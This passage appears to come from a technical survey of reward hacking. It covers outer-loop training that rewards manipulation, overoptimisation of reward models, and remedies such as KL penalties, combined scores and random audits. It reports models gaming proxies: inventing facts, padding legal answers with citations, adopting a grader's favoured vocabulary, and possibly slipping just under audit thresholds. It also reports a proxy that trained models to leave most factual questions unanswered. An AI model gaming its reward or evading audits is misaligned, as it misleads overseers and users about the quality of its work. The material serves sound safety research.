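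One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the reward on the next step. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so only the current reward counts and the agent should defect. Agents without an outer loop almost always defected.

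They then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest, and varies their learning rates. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The inner algorithm was still short-sighted, but the outer loop kept the agents that had benefited from their own earlier moves.

When population-based training was replaced with a policy-gradient outer loop that maximised the total reward over the last $T$ steps, cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than one. Population-based training could produce cooperation even at $T=1$, probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation coincides with good rewards.

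In a simulated news service, recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner, but they also changed their readers' interests more and shifted the readership faster. Krueger and colleagues built these effects of recommendations into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the outer loop can strengthen them. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

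The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefits of one agent's manipulation go to another. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except with small populations and very frequent outer updates, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

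A short horizon can therefore be useful. Suppose the office robot spends an evening moving every cup next to somebody's desk, which makes the next day's errands trivial. In the method of Rajendran and colleagues, the meta-gradient passes only through the policy's parameters and treats the state of the office as fixed, so the practice reward gets no direct credit for the rearranged cups. An outer loop that compares practice rewards by the next day's result would give credit for them. The sampling correction of Vuorio and colleagues, which credits a training signal for the data it leads the agent to collect, could have the same side effect if it covered the state of the office. This is an inference from the form of the derivative, since Krueger and colleagues did not test learned rewards. It suggests that a designer who extends the horizon to reduce bias should first check what else the policy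 can influence over the longer period.

### Reward models under pressure

Language-model training provides the best measurements of how a proxy diverges from a better measure of the intended goal. The standard experimental design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

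The gold score first rose and then fell. One method of optimisation was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger proxies and more preference data postponed the decline. Larger policies gained less from the training but did not overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues also pointed out that regressional error of the simple, normally distributed kind can't make the gold score fall, so either the errors followed a different distribution or another variant of Goodhart's law was at work.

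In more recent experiments, the true score often stops rising without collapsing. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from the Qwen and Llama families against proxies from the same families. Their gold score was the average of two larger reward models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the proxy's increase was not matched by an increase in the gold score. The gold score levelled off and fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a penalty on KL divergence from the original model.

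A flat average can hide undesirable behaviour. Neither proxy could check facts, but the Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail and the Llama proxy to advice on how to look something up. When asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, models trained on the Qwen proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Models trained on the Llama proxy invented less, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Training increased the errors that the proxies rewarded, but not agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, which both proxies missed but neither rewarded.

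In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed close to zero. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The proxy rewarded surface features such as citations and legal vocabulary, and the model produced more of them.

A reward model that is accurate before a policy trains on it is also not guaranteed to stay accurate during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes work on reward models that reason in writing before they give a score. On validation tasks, these models consistently beat versions that score directly, but the advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a policy trains on their scores.

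### Costly evaluations as targets

Expert reviews and thorough safety tests used to have some protection from this pressure, because they were too expensive to run thousands of times during training. Meta-gradients weaken that protection, because a few thousand expert judgements can tune a training signal, and the policy can then train on that signal for millions of responses. The evaluation doesn't have to be differentiable, since a policy-gradient estimate needs only the score of each sampled behaviour.

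If the experts slightly overrate confident writing, a search over ten training signals may happen to pick one that encourages it, but a gradient will adjust every parameter that encourages it. The designer also can no longer treat a rise in the expert score as independent evidence of quality, because the reward was tuned to raise that score.

The same derivative can serve as a warning instead. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a policy on a cheap proxy for an expert model's judgement and estimates how each update affects the expert's score. If $\Delta\theta$ is the update, the effect is approximately

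$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx\nabla_\theta J_{\text{expert}}\cdot\Delta\theta$$

This is the dot product at the centre of LIRPG, used here to judge the proxy. A negative value means the proxy is now pushing the policy in the wrong direction by the expert's standard. Such warnings are useful because proxies can fail quickly. A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores led to overoptimisation within 200 training steps in every round, while one that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust. The warning can't detect the expert's own mistakes, and if a designer tuned the proxy to keep the estimate positive, the estimate would become another target.

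### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty reduces the training reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from where it started. For a single decision, the best policy under a penalty of weight $\tau$ chooses each action in proportion to its initial probability times $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$. Starting from probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, this gives:

| Penalty weight $\tau$ | KL divergence | Score | True value |
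|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 0.81 | −0.24 |
| 0.05 | 4.46 | 0.99 | −0.97 |

A moderate penalty keeps most of the benefit and avoids the collapse, but the score column doesn't show where to stop. The designer needs at least some measurements of the true value to choose $\tau$.

The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty made training settle sooner without improving the gold score at any given distance. They warned that the result might depend on their settings. Wang and colleagues found that a single run with a looser penalty ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, while runs with stronger penalties ended at most 0.007 below theirs.

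Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance is also an imperfect measure of risk. A policy can move far from its starting point in directions where the score is accurate, or do damage with a small shift towards a nearby exploit. In the example, moving all of A's probability to B produces a KL divergence of about 0.70 and a true value of 0.58. The highest-scoring policy at the same distance has a true value of only 0.36 because it moves some probability to C.

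### Several scores and random audits

Combining scores helps if they make different mistakes. If a second score rated C at 0, training on the lower of the two scores would favor B. If it rated C at 0.7, training would still favor C. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for why combining reward models can reduce reward hacking. In practice, the result depends on whether the models share a weakness. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of two proxies from different model families. Neither proxy could check facts, and the policy's responses became longer and did worse than those of a policy trained on a single proxy.

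Audits bring the better score into training for a small share of the behaviour. Suppose the designer checks each choice with probability $p$, replaces its score with its true value, and subtracts a fine of $F$ times the amount by which the score was too high. For C, the score is 2 too high, so its average reward is

$$1-2p\,(1+F)$$

B becomes the better choice once $p(1+F)$ exceeds 0.2. Without a fine, the designer has to check more than 20% of choices. With a fine of 9, just over 2% is enough on average. But rare, severe fines make the training signal very noisy. If the policy chooses C 1% of the time, only about one choice in 5,000 will be a C that the designer checks at that rate, and its reward will be −19.

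Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off on the Qwen policy with a Qwen proxy. The audited policies had trained partly on the gold reward, so it was no longer a neutral test. The researchers instead had two language models from an unrelated family compare the trained policy's responses with those of the original.

| Training reward | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 66.6% |
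| 2% random audits, fine of 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% random audits, fine of 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits of suspicious responses, fine of 20 | 73.1% |
| Lower of two proxies | 61.4% |
| Proxy with a penalty for length | 60.4% |

The two kinds of random audit have the same expected fine, but frequent, mild audits worked much better than rare, severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. The targeted audits, which checked responses that one proxy rated much higher than another did, achieved the highest win rate, although random audits gained about as much per check. The policy can also learn to avoid a fixed audit rule. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit, though this could have been chance. Each result comes from two or three training runs with a small model.

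### An independent check

All these remedies require information about the goal that the score doesn't contain. The angle in the stopping rule, the weight of the KL penalty and the size of a fine are guesses until someone compares the policy's behaviour with what the designer wanted. A final test on fresh matches has to measure something the score leaves out, for instance by asking the staff whether their parcels arrived, rather than only counting errands in the same log.

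Wahi reports on a production system in which one language model looked for defects and another graded its explanations. An automatic procedure was revising the first model's instructions, and one revision raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. A second measure, the precision with which the system identified defects, revealed the problem. Precision had not changed, because the new instructions had only led the model to use vocabulary that the grader favored.

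The check also has to be large enough and continue throughout training. In the example with the rare exploit, C's probability falls to about 0.2% before it starts to rise. A designer who examined 100 of the policy's choices at that point would have about an 80% chance of seeing no case of C.
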